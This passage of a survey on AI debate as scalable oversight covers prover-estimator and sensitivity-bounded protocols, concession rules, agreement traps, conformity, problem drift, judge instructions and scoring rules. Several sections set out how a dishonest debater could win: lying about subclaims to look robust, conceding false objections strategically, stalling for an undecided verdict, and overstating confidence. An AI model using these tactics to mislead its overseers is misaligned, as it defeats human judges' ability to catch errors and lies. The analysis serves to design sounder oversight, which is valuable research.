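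The protocol guarantees honesty only in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply. Bob has a good reply to each of Alice's dishonest strategies, but the reply may differ from one strategy to another, because the proof constructs it by repeatedly playing Alice's strategy against itself. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so Alice might still gain by lying about a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply.

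In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models this way. The prover and estimator were Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, and they debated questions about long passages from QuALITY. Larger commercial models stood in for the judge. With the smallest models, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover barely changed. In a transcript from a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

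Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, not merely to scale. But they list the small models and shallow debates among their limitations. The protocol relies on breaking a claim into relevant parts, so a model that can't do this is a poor test of it. They also didn't test whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments.

### Checking sensitivity directly

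In October 2026, Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, published a protocol that replaces Bob's estimates with a calculation.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. An aggregation rule, which everyone has agreed on beforehand, combines these answers. If the result differs from Alice's answer to the claim, she loses immediately.
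3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above a limit, ρ, Alice loses immediately.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.
5. After a fixed number of levels, the judge decides the remaining claim, called a leaf. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer to it, and Bob wins if not.

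Bob only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false, so ordinary software could probably do his job. It also doesn't matter if Alice knows more than he does.

The aggregation rule might count a claim as true if all or most of its subclaims are true. It must also reject any decomposition that doesn't settle the claim. In the ice cube debate, for example, it would have to reject the three true but misleading claims about the air bubble. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify whether a decomposition is valid. They let the rule reject valid decompositions that are hard to verify, and Alice loses if it rejects hers. The protocol therefore catches false subclaims but relies on someone else to identify a misleading framework.

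### Fractional block sensitivity

Bob measures sensitivity using fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims such that reversing Alice's stated answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. If the conclusion needs every subclaim to be true, each subclaim is a sensitive block on its own, but if it needs only a majority, a sensitive block usually has to contain several.

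Bob gives each sensitive block *B* a weight *w<sub>B</sub>* of zero or more. For any one subclaim, the weights of all the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight he can reach:

> maximise Σ *w<sub>B</sub>* over all sensitive blocks *B*, subject to Σ *w<sub>B</sub>* ≤ 1 over the blocks containing *i*, for every subclaim *i*

Fractional block sensitivity is defined by a linear program, in which both the total to be maximized and the constraints are weighted sums. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong and the fractional block sensitivity is 4, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors coincide in the most damaging way. The factor ρ in the current version of prover-estimator debate also limits fractional block sensitivity.

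Every linear program has a counterpart, called its dual, and here the two have the same optimal value. The dual gives a weight *t<sub>i</sub>* of zero or more to each subclaim instead of each block, and looks for the smallest total:

> minimise Σ *t<sub>i</sub>* over all subclaims *i*, subject to Σ *t<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 1 over the subclaims in *B*, for every sensitive block *B*

Bob picks the next subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights add up to 4, he picks a subclaim of weight ½ with probability 1/8. A complicated rule with many subclaims can have too many sensitive blocks to list, but the calculation for a majority vote is a single division.

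### A majority vote over 99 papers

Li and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that must justify a statistical assumption in a research project. Suppose everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of the papers meet both conditions. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66.

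Every sensitive block therefore contains at least 17 of the 66 papers. Bob gets the smallest possible total weight by giving each paper a weight of 1/17, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 4. If Alice's conclusion is false, there is at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, that she is wrong about a paper drawn at random from her 66.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Number she must be wrong about if the claim is false | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking one of them |
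|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | At least 50 | 2.0 | At least 51% |
| 66 | At least 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| 60 | At least 11 | 5.5 | At least 18% |
| 55 | At least 6 | 9.2 | At least 11% |
| 50 | At least 1 | 50 | At least 2% |

If Alice counts 50 of 99 papers as supporting the claim, a single mistake reverses the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. If the limit is 4, Alice loses before anyone reads a paper, even if all 50 do support the claim.

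### The chance of catching a lie

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, but she passes both checks. She must be wrong about some subclaims, because correct answers would have led to the correct conclusion. Reversing her wrong answers would correct them and reverse her conclusion, so those subclaims form a sensitive block. The weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a subclaim she is wrong about.

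Alice then has to defend that wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After *d* levels, the chance that she either has failed a check or is still defending a wrong answer is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. In the second case, the judge rules against her.

With a limit of 4 and three levels, one run catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/64. An honest Alice who knows the answers and has a decomposition within the limit never loses, so the operator can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses once. About 191 runs give a 95% chance of catching a lie. By comparison, the full tree has 970,299 leaves if every claim has 99 subclaims. The result holds for each question separately, whatever Alice does, and the same honest strategy works for Bob every time, neither of which prover-estimator debate guarantees.

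These figures assume that the judge is always right about the leaf. If the judge were wrong in 1% of runs, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 191 runs about 85% of the time. The operator could require several losses before rejecting her answer, but this works only if the judge errs much less often than the protocol catches a lie, which may happen in only one of every 64 runs.

The theorems leave out such mistakes because formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. Some leaves may also stay hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another AI system is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026). Experts may disagree about such questions even after a debate has isolated them.

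Alice also writes the subclaims, so she can choose ones that people tend to misjudge. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post gave the example of people who always think negative-sounding claims are improbable. Irving replied that a systematic bias like this could cause trouble even if people judged every branch of the tree, though some protocols might withstand certain biases.

### Why no protocol can do much better

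Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of human judgements that any such protocol needs. They assume that the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask a person a question, that every decomposition in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and that no two leaves contain the same question. A protocol then needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>*d*</sup> answers to be right with probability 1 − ε. At a sensitivity of 4, with three levels and 95% reliability, that is 58 answers, compared with 191 runs of the protocol. The bound applies even if an honest Bob works with the judge and both can see the whole tree.

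The proof compares a possible world where Alice is right with one where people would give the opposite answer at a few leaves, just enough to make her wrong. A checker who never asks about those leaves can't tell the two worlds apart. If the argument is highly sensitive, there is always a set of such leaves that the checker will probably miss.

This doesn't contradict Brown-Cohen and colleagues' earlier result that a judge needs to read very little. They counted only what the judge reads, whereas the lower bound also counts Bob's questions. With doubly-efficient debate, Bob could work through all 970,299 leaves and show the judge only one, but recursion was meant to save him that work.

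To beat the bound, a protocol would need to use more information about human judgement than people's answers to particular questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a way to check a single AI system without an opponent. It works if the human judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern, or if errors in a small fraction of them would not change the result. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can examine human judgement as if it were computer code. Under their rules, Bob draws the next subclaim at random even if he can see which one is false. They leave open whether he could do better by using what he knows.

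### Which honest arguments the limit excludes

An argument that needs all of its subclaims to be true has a sensitivity equal to their number. With a limit of 4, Alice can offer at most four such subclaims at a time. She can still present a long proof by dividing it into four parts, dividing each part into four more, and so on. A proof of 1,024 steps takes five levels, and she passes every check. But if one step is wrong, a single run has only a 1/1,024 chance of finding it, the same as if Bob had picked a step at random. It would take about 3,067 runs to raise that chance to 95%. The protocol therefore doesn't help with long proofs, because the judge could check every step with a third as many judgements.

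The limit is much easier to meet when arguing that something is wrong. If Alice says that a proof fails, she has to name only one false step, and the sensitivity is 1. The same is true if she claims that something exists and gives an example. The limit is hardest to meet for claims that something has no flaws at all, such as that a contract has no misplaced commas or that a program has no security holes. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice supply many tests, which together can make it likely that the code works even if no single test is convincing. That is a weaker claim than that the code has no security holes.

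Li and colleagues consider the limit natural for arguments that rely on imprecise human judgements, where small doubts about many necessary steps add up. Scientists similarly test a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies, by leaving out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

This defence is weaker when each step is reliable. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, and using debate for less precise claims. But this wouldn't help with the OpenAI team's physics problems, where honest arguments had dozens of informal steps.

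In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and Irving agreed. Barnes also said she didn't think prover-estimator debate solved the original examples. She had always seen the difficulty as distinguishing honest arguments from obfuscated ones.

Barnes would like a protocol that can recognise when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. In the RSA-2048 example, they could find any flaw in the proof of the primality test, but not in the claims about factors. A limit on sensitivity treats the two arguments alike, because both need every step to be true. Barnes also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have been able to build more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

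Excluding honest arguments can also reward lying. Suppose only fragile arguments support the true answer. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, Alice loses every time she gives that answer. If she gives the false answer and lies about the subclaims to make the argument look robust, she may lose only one run in 64. Even over 191 runs, she could go uncaught about 5% of the time, so training would favour the lie. A designer could prevent this by letting Alice decline to answer at a smaller penalty. In prover-estimator debate, the operator can at least detect the problem, because Alice's average reward falls below a known level if she has no stable arguments.

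## Letting debaters concede or change their answer

A debater may discover during a debate that its own answer is wrong. Most of the protocols so far give it no reason to say so, because they reward it for defending the answer it started with. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a debate about a number puzzle in which this happens. The task is to identify which of five values is the correct intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. The answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24.

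OpenAI's model GPT-4o had to defend the answer 6. For five rounds it called 6 the crucial step, but the only way it offered to reach 24 was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. By the fourth round it had accepted that its opponent's solution was valid and complained instead that fractions made it complicated. The judge chose correctly, but most of GPT-4o's text was a distraction.

### Fixed sides and open sides

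Fixing the debaters' sides guarantees opposition, which can make a verdict more accurate. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies to Enhance Requirements Engineering with Large Language Models*, Oriol, Motger and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort 621 software requirements into those that describe what a program does and those that describe qualities such as speed. Working alone, it got 72.6% right. When two copies argued for opposite labels and a third decided, accuracy rose to 81.6%, even though one copy always defended the wrong label. Letting the copies reply to each other raised accuracy only to 82.5%, so most of the benefit came from having a case for each side.

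If debaters cannot concede or change their answer, the one defending the wrong answer may mislead the judge. Fixed sides can also distort comparisons between protocols. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Elasky and colleagues note that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tests versions in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, chooses which answer to defend.

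With open sides, debaters can also change their answers as the discussion proceeds. This makes the debate less like a contest and more like a joint inquiry, which argumentation theorists treat as a different type of dialogue with different rules, as a later section explains. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) gives an example in which two models discuss students at elite institutions, where talent and hard work have a correlation of −0.66. One model concluded that talent affects how hard students work. The other replied that talent and hard work each help a student get in, so admitted students who have less of one tend to have more of the other. The first model then changed its answer without a judge having to decide between them.

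Vamosi ran this format on 10,112 questions about cause and effect, with two open-source reasoning models and at most four rounds. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 87.5% and Qwen3's from 84.2% to 89.4%. The models ended in disagreement on only 148 questions. But they were generally as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and they conceded more often when the opponent was more confident. If both debaters settle on a wrong answer, neither will point out the error to the judge.

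### Finding the crux

In Disagreement Resolution, a five-step protocol from Jiang and colleagues, two models look for the crux, which is the disputed premise, inference or subquestion that their disagreement depends on. The idea comes from mediation, in which a third party helps people resolve a dispute themselves instead of ruling on it.

1. Each model answers the question separately and explains its reasoning.
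2. If the answers differ, each model reads the other's answer and reasoning. It lists every point of conflict and says whether its own argument is stronger on that point, the other's is, or neither is convincing.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's. It then restates its reasoning and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. If the models now agree, the discussion stops. Otherwise they repeat steps 2 and 3, for up to five turns.
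5. The judge reads the final positions. It can confirm an agreement or override it. If the models still disagree, it decides whose reasoning is stronger.

The models revise their answers at the same time, so they may swap answers and still disagree. More often, both end up with the right answer or both with the wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

They tested the protocol on 620 multiple-choice questions from three difficult benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept only questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at the start. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. For comparison, the judges also answered alone and after reading explanations that the two models had written without seeing each other's work.

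| Models in discussion | Judge alone | Separate explanations | Debate with fixed sides | Disagreement Resolution | Stronger model's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and benchmark. Part of the reason is that debate scored below the 50% expected from tossing a coin between the two answers, so either the arguments misled the judges or the judges picked answers that neither debater was defending.

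An operator who knew which model was stronger could have done slightly better, on average, by using that model's first answer. Jiang and colleagues therefore also ran the test on a reduced set of questions, where each model was right about half the time. On these questions, Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations and its scores averaged about 59%, so the discussion seems to improve on what either model could answer alone.

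The judge, GPT-4o-mini, added very little. It accepted 605 of the 607 agreements it saw, although its overall accuracy implies that more than 200 of them were wrong. The models' stated confidence would not have helped it much, because the published calibration scores imply an average confidence of roughly 63% to 74% whether a model ended a turn on the right answer or the wrong one. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its turns, so the result for its pair with Claude depended mostly on whether Claude was right.

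The results hold only if at least one model starts with the right answer, because two models that share an error have nothing to discuss. Both models also have to follow the instruction to look for the truth. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a dishonest model would be a similar problem for debate. But debate is meant for training, where a model may learn to be dishonest if dishonesty wins debates, and they did not train any models. A model rewarded for having its answer accepted could learn to keep defending it until the other model gave in.

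### When agreement beats a verdict

A short calculation shows when changing sides helps. Suppose that with fixed sides, the judge picks the right answer with probability *q*. With open sides, the debaters agree on a share *a* of the questions, and a share *c* of those agreements are correct. If the judge accepts every agreement and still has a probability *q* of being right about the rest, then:

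> accuracy with open sides = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*q*
>
> gain over fixed sides = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*q* − *q* = *a*(*c* − *q*)

Agreement therefore helps only when *c* is greater than *q*. Suppose the debaters agree on 90% of questions and 65% of their agreements are correct. If the judge is right half the time, open sides raise accuracy from 50% to 63.5%. If the judge is right 80% of the time, open sides lower accuracy from 80% to 66.5%. The effect in either direction grows as the debaters agree more often.

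The questions debaters agree on may be easier than the rest, so *q* should be how often the judge would have been right about those same questions with fixed sides. A low rate of unresolved disputes does not indicate whether *c* exceeds *q*.

Letting debaters concede or change their answer can produce higher or lower accuracy than ordinary debate. On GPQA, with Gemma-3-4B as judge, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking reached 74.3% when they had this option, against 46.8% for debate. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always agreed, but only about 38% of their agreements were correct. With the same judge, debate reached 44.3% and separate explanations reached 56.8%.

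The comparison also depends on who judges. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with GPT-4o and Claude, debate did better by about three percentage points. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that *q* may be higher for people than for the weak models that judged most of these discussions. If a protocol met the OpenAI team's 90% target, debaters would have to be right more than 90% of the time when they agreed for changing sides to help.

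### Agreement without persuasion

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines why models change their answers in round-table debates. It first measures how often they do so without outside influence. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions. Where they disagreed, each copy reconsidered its answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

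Working alone, the copies changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept in that test, 29.3% changed to another copy's answer when the copies could see the others' choices. These changes corrected 349 wrong answers, made 295 right answers wrong, and replaced 316 wrong answers with other wrong ones. Reading the others' reasoning made individual answers more accurate, but a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies had read one another's reasoning or only reconsidered alone. A test of open-sided debate therefore needs a comparison in which the debaters reconsider without an opponent.

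In another test, the researchers controlled how many of a copy's four peers were right. Accuracy was 5.6% when none were right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measures how often agents in a correct minority switch to a wrong majority's answer. In standard round-table debate with the model Qwen3-8B, they did so in 22.5% to 51.4% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Training the agents to choose whom to consult reduced the rate to between 12.5% and 18.3%.

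A model that joins the majority may still process the question as it did before. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" The model answers Madrid, and then three scripted peers all say Rome. Nobody mentions Spain or Italy, so the researchers could look for the unstated country in the model's internal activity when it answered again.

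The share of agents that gave in ranged from 8% to 90% across four models. In three of the models, agents that gave in still represented the original country, which appeared among the 100 highest-ranked words 85, 22 and 24 percentage points more often than an unrelated country did. In the fourth, Llama 3.1, the difference was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief. Even so, an agreement reached this way is weaker evidence for the judge than it appears to be.

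The researchers also found that a single peer rarely changed an agent's answer, so having only two debaters may remove much of the pressure to give in. When they hid the earlier answer from the smallest Qwen model, it gave in 89% of the time instead of 8%. Letting a debater see its own earlier answer may therefore make it less likely to give in too easily, at least for some models.

### Problem drift

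Long discussions can also go wrong after the participants have agreed. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) call this "problem drift", a decline in performance over several turns as agents diverge from the task. Three copies of Llama 3.1, each playing a different expert, discussed a problem for seven turns and voted on a solution after each turn. In 99% of cases they first agreed within two turns, and then had to keep talking.

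Drift occurred in 7% to 89% of discussions, depending on the task. It was most common in open-ended writing tasks, where agents kept making small changes to the wording. It was rarer on multiple-choice questions but did more damage there, because it turned right answers into wrong ones. Of the discussions that drifted, 9% to 45% later recovered.

Eight human experts examined 170 excerpts from these discussions. They found a lack of progress in 60, poor feedback in 45, and a lack of clarity in 43. Only 35 showed agents going off topic or ignoring instructions. Drift is measured as a fall in the score, so it also includes discussions that stay on topic but make the answer worse. A rule that keeps debaters on one claim would not prevent all drift.

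The remedies helped only partly. On one benchmark, 49 of 373 discussions drifted. Redoing the turn where the score fell reduced this to about 36, and adding an agent to give feedback reduced it to about 40. But the researchers used the correct answers to find the turns where the score fell. When a model had to detect drift without those answers, only 15% of its warnings were right.

Disagreement Resolution avoids this kind of drift by stopping as soon as the models agree, but it also stops when they agree on an error. A designer who lets debaters change sides could have a fresh copy of the model argue against any answer they agree on, so that the judge still hears an objection.

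### Why competitive debaters don't concede

In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the proposer's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. A critic that conceded would have given up the few votes it might have won with a weak objection, which helps explain why the critic rarely conceded after training.

Suppose a debater gets 100 points for winning and none for losing or conceding, and it thinks it has a 10% chance of persuading the judge. It will continue, because continuing earns 10 points on average. If it lost 5 points for continuing to another round, it would concede once its chance fell below 5%. Awarding 20 points for conceding instead would make it concede below 20%.

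Both incentives depend on the chance of winning rather than on who is right, so an honest debater whose judge has misunderstood the question would also take the 20 points. Those points also have to come out of the winner's 100. If the winner still got all 100, the two debaters would score 120 between them whenever one conceded, and two copies of the same model might learn to end debates immediately.

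*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes scoring that isn't zero-sum, so that a dishonest debater has a reason to stop arguing. After a reader objected, its author conceded that the essay gave little argument for this. If the dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell that debater from an honest one, however the game is scored.

Another approach is to let the judge decide when to stop, so the debate can end without either debater conceding. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge states a probability for each answer during the debate, and their final score depends partly on how many times they chose to continue.

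Debaters could also state probabilities, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A debater that now gives its answer a 10% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.09 if it reports 10% and 0.73 if it claims 90%. This rewards debaters for conceding gradually as their confidence falls, but if the outcome is the judge's verdict, they learn to predict that verdict. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) suggests rewarding each message for how much it adds to what earlier messages revealed about the correct answer. A concession could earn a reward under that rule, but training would need questions with known answers.

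### Conceding part of a case

A debater can often accept an objection without giving up its answer. The recursive rules from 2019 encourage this even though the game is zero-sum. This is because a debater can lose the whole debate by challenging a sound objection, while conceding it doesn't hurt its case if the answer doesn't depend on the point.

In the dispute over the warehouse roof, suppose one debater concedes that the panels would go on the old roof and that this roof can hold 40 kilograms per square metre, but maintains that the panels and their mountings weigh less than that. The debaters no longer need to discuss the new wing or the payback period, and the judge only has to check the weight. If the debater also concedes that the panels weigh more than 40 kilograms per square metre, it has no argument left and should lose.

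Letting debaters concede or change their answer works only if the rules specify what follows from a concession. The debater has to name the point it accepts and stand by that concession for the rest of the debate. Such a rule would have stopped the critics that called a proposal correct and then condemned it in their last turn. The debater should also have to explain why its answer still holds despite the concession. Otherwise it could agree with every objection, sound reasonable, and repeat its conclusion unchanged.

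Silence should not automatically count as a concession, because a debater may have run out of space. Guidance on how to treat an unanswered objection belongs in the judge's instructions.

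## Telling the judge how to decide

In the recursive debates at OpenAI, the judge decided only who had won the final round. The team also told the judge to assume that at least one debater never lied or misled. If the judge found compelling evidence that a debater had done either, that debater should lose. The judge could take a claim as true if both debaters agreed on it.

The penalty for lying and the trust in agreed claims both follow from the assumption that one debater is perfectly honest. If the judge catches Alice in a lie, Bob must be the honest one. A claim both debaters accept must be true, because an honest debater wouldn't have agreed to it otherwise. These rules make the judge's job easier. A non-expert who reads two long arguments about floating ice may not know which is stronger overall, but can see that a debater first counted the trapped air as part of the iceberg and later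 left it out.

These instructions can conflict. Suppose the debater who did better in the final round misquoted its opponent two rounds earlier. If the judge decides the debate on that lie, debaters will search earlier rounds for slips, and the debate will lose its focus. If the judge ignores it, debaters can lie without penalty unless the opponent makes the lie the subject of the next round. A designer has to say which instruction takes priority.

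A judge who trusts agreed claims also relies on the honest debater being correct, not just truthful. Two copies of one model may share a mistaken belief and therefore both sincerely accept a false claim.

### When both debaters lie

Early in self-play, neither debater is likely to be perfectly honest. The OpenAI team knew its assumption might be false, but argued that honesty is still the best strategy if it beats every kind of dishonest play more than half the time. This holds however the judge decides between two dishonest debaters.

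For example, suppose an honest debater beats each of two lies, A and B, 60% of the time, while B beats A 90% of the time. When both debaters are honest, each wins half the time, and a debater that switched to either lie would win only 40%. If a debater lies, its opponent can win more than half the time by being honest, so no other pair of strategies is stable.

The same win rates could make training go wrong. Against an opponent that uses lie A, honesty wins 60% of the time and lie B wins 90%. A model that learns from its recent results will therefore move from lie A to lie B, and may then move to a third lie that beats B.

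The team also worried that the judge might reward only complete honesty. A model that lies constantly would then gain nothing by lying a little less, so training could not gradually make it more honest.

One reader thought that the penalty for a demonstrated lie might provide such a path, because the debater that lies more will usually get caught first. Suppose that in 30% of rounds one debater tells a lie its opponent can expose, and the other does so in 10%. If the debate ends in the first round where the judge catches only one of them, the less dishonest debater wins about 79% of the time. This depends on how judges treat lies that don't affect the answer, because a debater caught in a lie will say that the point was irrelevant. Accepting that excuse makes the penalty a weaker signal of which debater is more honest, but if the judge never accepts it, an honest debater can lose over a careless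 slip.

### Conceded, challenged and missing objections

Under the OpenAI rules, a debate can end because no objection remains in dispute. The team told judges to consider that the debaters had conceded all the objections and had no more to make. The team was fairly sure this was the wrong way to interpret such a debate, but they had no better rule.

Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning. Its opponent has a 10% chance, so the opponent gains by raising any objection, even a false one, that it could win more than 10% of the time. Suppose it raises a false objection that it would win 15% of the time. If the honest debater challenges the objection and the debate comes to depend on it, the honest debater's chance of winning falls to 85%. If the honest debater concedes and the judge considers the point minor, its chance might fall only to 88%. A debater that cares only about winning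 will therefore concede an objection it knows to be false.

The judge could respond by treating every concession as a serious admission. Conceding might then reduce the debater's chance of winning to 70%, so the debater would challenge the false objection instead. Concessions would become better evidence, but the opponent could force a round on any objection with a 15% chance of success. How the judge should read a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on how the judge reads concessions.

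| What the judge sees | Natural reading | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A conceded objection | The objection is sound | Challenging it may have carried more risk than conceding it |
| A challenged objection | The debater has a good answer | The debater may have been losing anyway |
| No objection | The claim is sound | The opponent may know that the argument is wrong but not where |

In free text, a debater can also leave an objection unanswered. Under the OpenAI rules, a lack of space doesn't excuse this, because marking an objection as conceded or challenged takes one word. In a format without such marks, the judge should probably count silence against a debater only if the debater had room to reply in a later turn and the objection would change the answer.

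### Allowing the judge to say "undecided"

A judge who has to choose a winner may be guessing. When readers of an essay discussed how to score debates, one suggested letting the judge say "I don't know", in which case the debaters would either split the reward or get nothing. This would let the judge accept only answers they had been able to check. The essay's author replied that dishonest arguments can make people feel sure when they shouldn't. He imagined a judge who approves any travel route the AI system calls "peaceful" or "democratic" without checking the distance, and who would never think of answering "undecided".

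Allowing an undecided verdict also gives a losing debater a reason to aim for a draw. The OpenAI team worried that debaters might delay or create confusion to force one. Suppose winning is worth 100 points and a debater has a 10% chance of winning, so it expects 10 points. If an undecided verdict splits the reward, the debater gets 50 points for confusing the judge. If an undecided verdict earns no points, the debater does better to keep its 10% chance of winning.

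More generally, if both debaters get *d* points for an undecided verdict, any debater whose chance of winning is below *d*% gains by stalling. A designer who wants to allow undecided verdicts should therefore award very few points for them. Stalling mostly hurts the honest debater, which loses a reward it would probably have won.

The judge doesn't need an undecided verdict for questions with no single right answer, such as whether viruses are alive. As with the question of whether the King of France is bald, a debater can offer a better answer than "yes" or "no", in this case that it depends on the definition of life. An undecided verdict also doesn't help with a choice between two actions, because someone still has to choose.

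### Scoring claims by their probability

Choosing a winner also causes problems when the honest answer is uncertain. In the Barnes and Christiano example above, a dishonest debater who says 99.99% usually beats an honest one who correctly says 98%. Training a model to win as often as possible would therefore teach it to overstate its confidence.

Their solution is a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater its best average score when it reports the probability it actually believes. One such rule is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the debater gave to what turned out to be true. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better.

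| Outcome | How often | Score for saying 98% | Score for saying 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98% | −0.020 | −0.0001 |
| The claim is false | 2% | −3.912 | −9.210 |
| Average | | −0.098 | −0.184 |

The dishonest debater gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so the honest debater scores better on average. Barnes and Christiano informally describe this as measuring the evidence for one debater over the other. A true claim barely distinguishes them, but a false one strongly favors the honest debater, which gave the claim a 2% chance of being false, 200 times the 0.01% its opponent gave.

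Debaters must therefore train to maximise their average score instead of their chance of winning. Training this way is slow, because in this example the honest debater outscores its opponent in only one debate in 50. A debater that states a probability of 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity, so in practice a designer needs to cap the probability that debaters can state.

As with the squared penalty in the previous section, debaters learn to predict the judge if scoring treats the judge's verdict as the truth. If a claim is certainly true but the judge rejects it 3% of the time, a debater gets its best average score by giving the claim a 97% probability.

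### People and models as judges

All these instructions are written for a judge who can follow an argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested people and AI models on ten topics in science and technology. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government had funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn.

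The study used the answers of 507 people across five experiments. Each person first chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. About half began with a correct general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist. The AI judges followed a similar procedure.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant? |
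|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Of the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, 19 corrected a wrong answer and 4 changed a right one to a wrong one. This is good evidence that debate helped them more than it misled them. But their initial accuracy was ten points below the consultancy group's, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was also far below the OpenAI team's 90% target and, with so few people, not clearly better than tossing a coin.

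The models gained less from debate than the people did, but most of the larger models were still right much more often, probably because they had seen the facts in training. The researchers also gave some models a general belief, true or false, in their instructions. Accuracy for these models started near 50%. Debate raised it from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but barely changed it for Claude Sonnet 4. The instructions told each model to answer from its assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled that conflict.

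Combining several people's verdicts worked better than relying on one. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three after the fact and counted their votes. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes counted in proportion to confidence. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when two to four people talked about the debate with a neutral coordinator.

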